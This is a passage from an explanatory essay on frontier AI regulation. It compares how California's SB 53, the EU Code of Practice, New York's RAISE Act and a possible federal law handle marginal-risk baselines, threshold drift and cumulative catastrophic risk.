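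The law also makes a fixed baseline somewhat harder to abandon. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so OpenAI could not quietly move its baseline from 2021 to 2026. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a careless claim of low marginal risk might break this rule.

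No California agency is responsible for adding up the risk from all developers. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. These summaries could reveal some trends, but probably not a rise in the chance of a rare catastrophe. Developers also send summaries of the catastrophic risk from using models internally to the office, which keeps them confidential.

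### Comparison in the EU code

The European code gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must show that the risks from each of their most advanced models, including the "overall systemic risk", are acceptable with a margin of safety. Each company defines its own risk levels, mainly by what a model can do. The code's standard is closer to absolute than marginal, although "overall" seems to mean the combined risk from one model, not from all companies' models.

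The code uses comparison in two main ways. First, it exempts a model from its security commitment, which covers protection against theft, leaks and intruders, if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This rule applies the counterfactual-availability argument, and it is mostly a good one, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

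The exemption does not require the open model to be safe, so each better open release can exempt more closed models. The exemption also refers to capabilities in general. Kimi K3, an open model, was close to the frontier on general tests but well behind it in hacking, so a closed model might be less capable than an open one overall and still be the better hacking tool. A free alternative also does not protect customers from an intruder who tampers with the model they use.

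The second use concerns a "similarly safe or safer model". According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the developer must show, partly through comparable benchmark scores, that its model is similar to one already shown to comply with the code. A careless rival's model would not qualify as the reference.

A developer that meets this test gets less scrutiny. It does not have to use independent outside evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report to the AI Office. It can also skip the six-monthly update of that report if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified. It must still explain to the AI Office why the comparison is valid, and must still find the model's risks acceptable.

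Comparing a new model with a similar one that has already been tested is a much better use of comparison than a competitor clause, because the developer can do less testing without lowering the standard. But if the evaluators missed a danger in the earlier model, they may never find it in the new one, because they test it less.

Williams and colleagues think the code permits comparison with open models for security risks, but find it less clear whether companies may use competitors' models as a baseline for safety risks, such as misuse by customers. The text supports this reading, because the commitment on security has an explicit exemption that the commitment on safety measures lacks. But the code describes the weapons risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" without specifying a baseline, so a company could argue that another model had already lowered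 those barriers. The AI Office could settle the question by stating that only sources other than AI models count toward the baseline, as California does for information.

The code also requires companies to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a release would no longer hold, and to update their report if one of them occurs. A company that relied on a rival's model being available would therefore have to reconsider that justification if the rival withdrew the model.

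### Laws that follow the frontier

The thresholds that determine which models the two regimes cover are also a moving baseline, though a less obvious one. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models at the frontier. In Europe, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The people who led the code's drafting designed it for about 5 to 15 companies. They want the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold because it may soon cover hundreds of models.

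Regulators have limited staff, so they have good reason to concentrate on the most advanced models. But if they raise the threshold whenever the frontier advances, a model that needed careful assessment one year may need none a few years later, even though it is just as dangerous. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

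### New York and a federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar general approach to California's SB 53. When SB 53 passed, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described it as mirroring the New York measure, which was then still pending. This comparison is too broad to show that both laws use the same baseline. An important detail in New York's law, or in any federal bill, is whether "publicly available" information includes other AI models' answers. If it does, each release can lower the marginal risk of the next.

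A federal law could also remove California's baseline, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the federal framework it reviewed could displace state laws before the federal system can function. The framework also uses the term "severe risk" in its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. If Congress passed those provisions unchanged, they would replace a clear statutory baseline with a term that leaves the choice of baseline open.

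### Which rules would stop the drift

In the earlier example, each new model is 20% riskier than the last, and the fixed limit is twice the starting risk. A careless company might also release a model with five times the starting risk. The proposed rules would have very different effects.

| Rule | Effect on gradual drift | Effect of the careless release on other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline and limit | Stops the fourth model | None, as their limit stays the same |
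| Reporting both kinds of risk | Reveals the drift | They must report the higher total |
| Cap on cumulative risk | Stops the fourth model | They can't add any more risk |
| No comparison between open releases | Stops open models at a fixed limit, if there is one | They can't cite it to justify an open release, if it was open |
| Comparison only with safe models | Stops the drift if small increases don't count as "similar" | They can't use it as a baseline |
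| Shared monitoring | Reveals the drift | They face closer attention, but no new limit |

A fixed baseline and a cumulative cap both answer the objection in this example, but only the cap would work if many developers each released a different model just below the limit. The cap would also be the hardest rule to apply, and the harshest on careful companies once others had used up the allowed total. Restricting comparisons to safe models would stop one company from lowering everyone's standards, but a regulator would still need a limit for models more dangerous than any approved one.

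Reporting and monitoring make drift visible. This visibility may be enough for hosted models if a government is willing to order changes or withdrawals, but for open-weight models the warning could easily come too late.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and objects to institutions using the concept of marginal risk at all, because they can use it to justify unacceptable risks. But abandoning the concept would make a cap unworkable, since a regulator has to know how much risk each release adds to count that risk against the cap. It would be more useful to stop treating a small addition as sufficient grounds for release. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code limits the combined risk from all developers, so companies could comply with both while the total kept rising.
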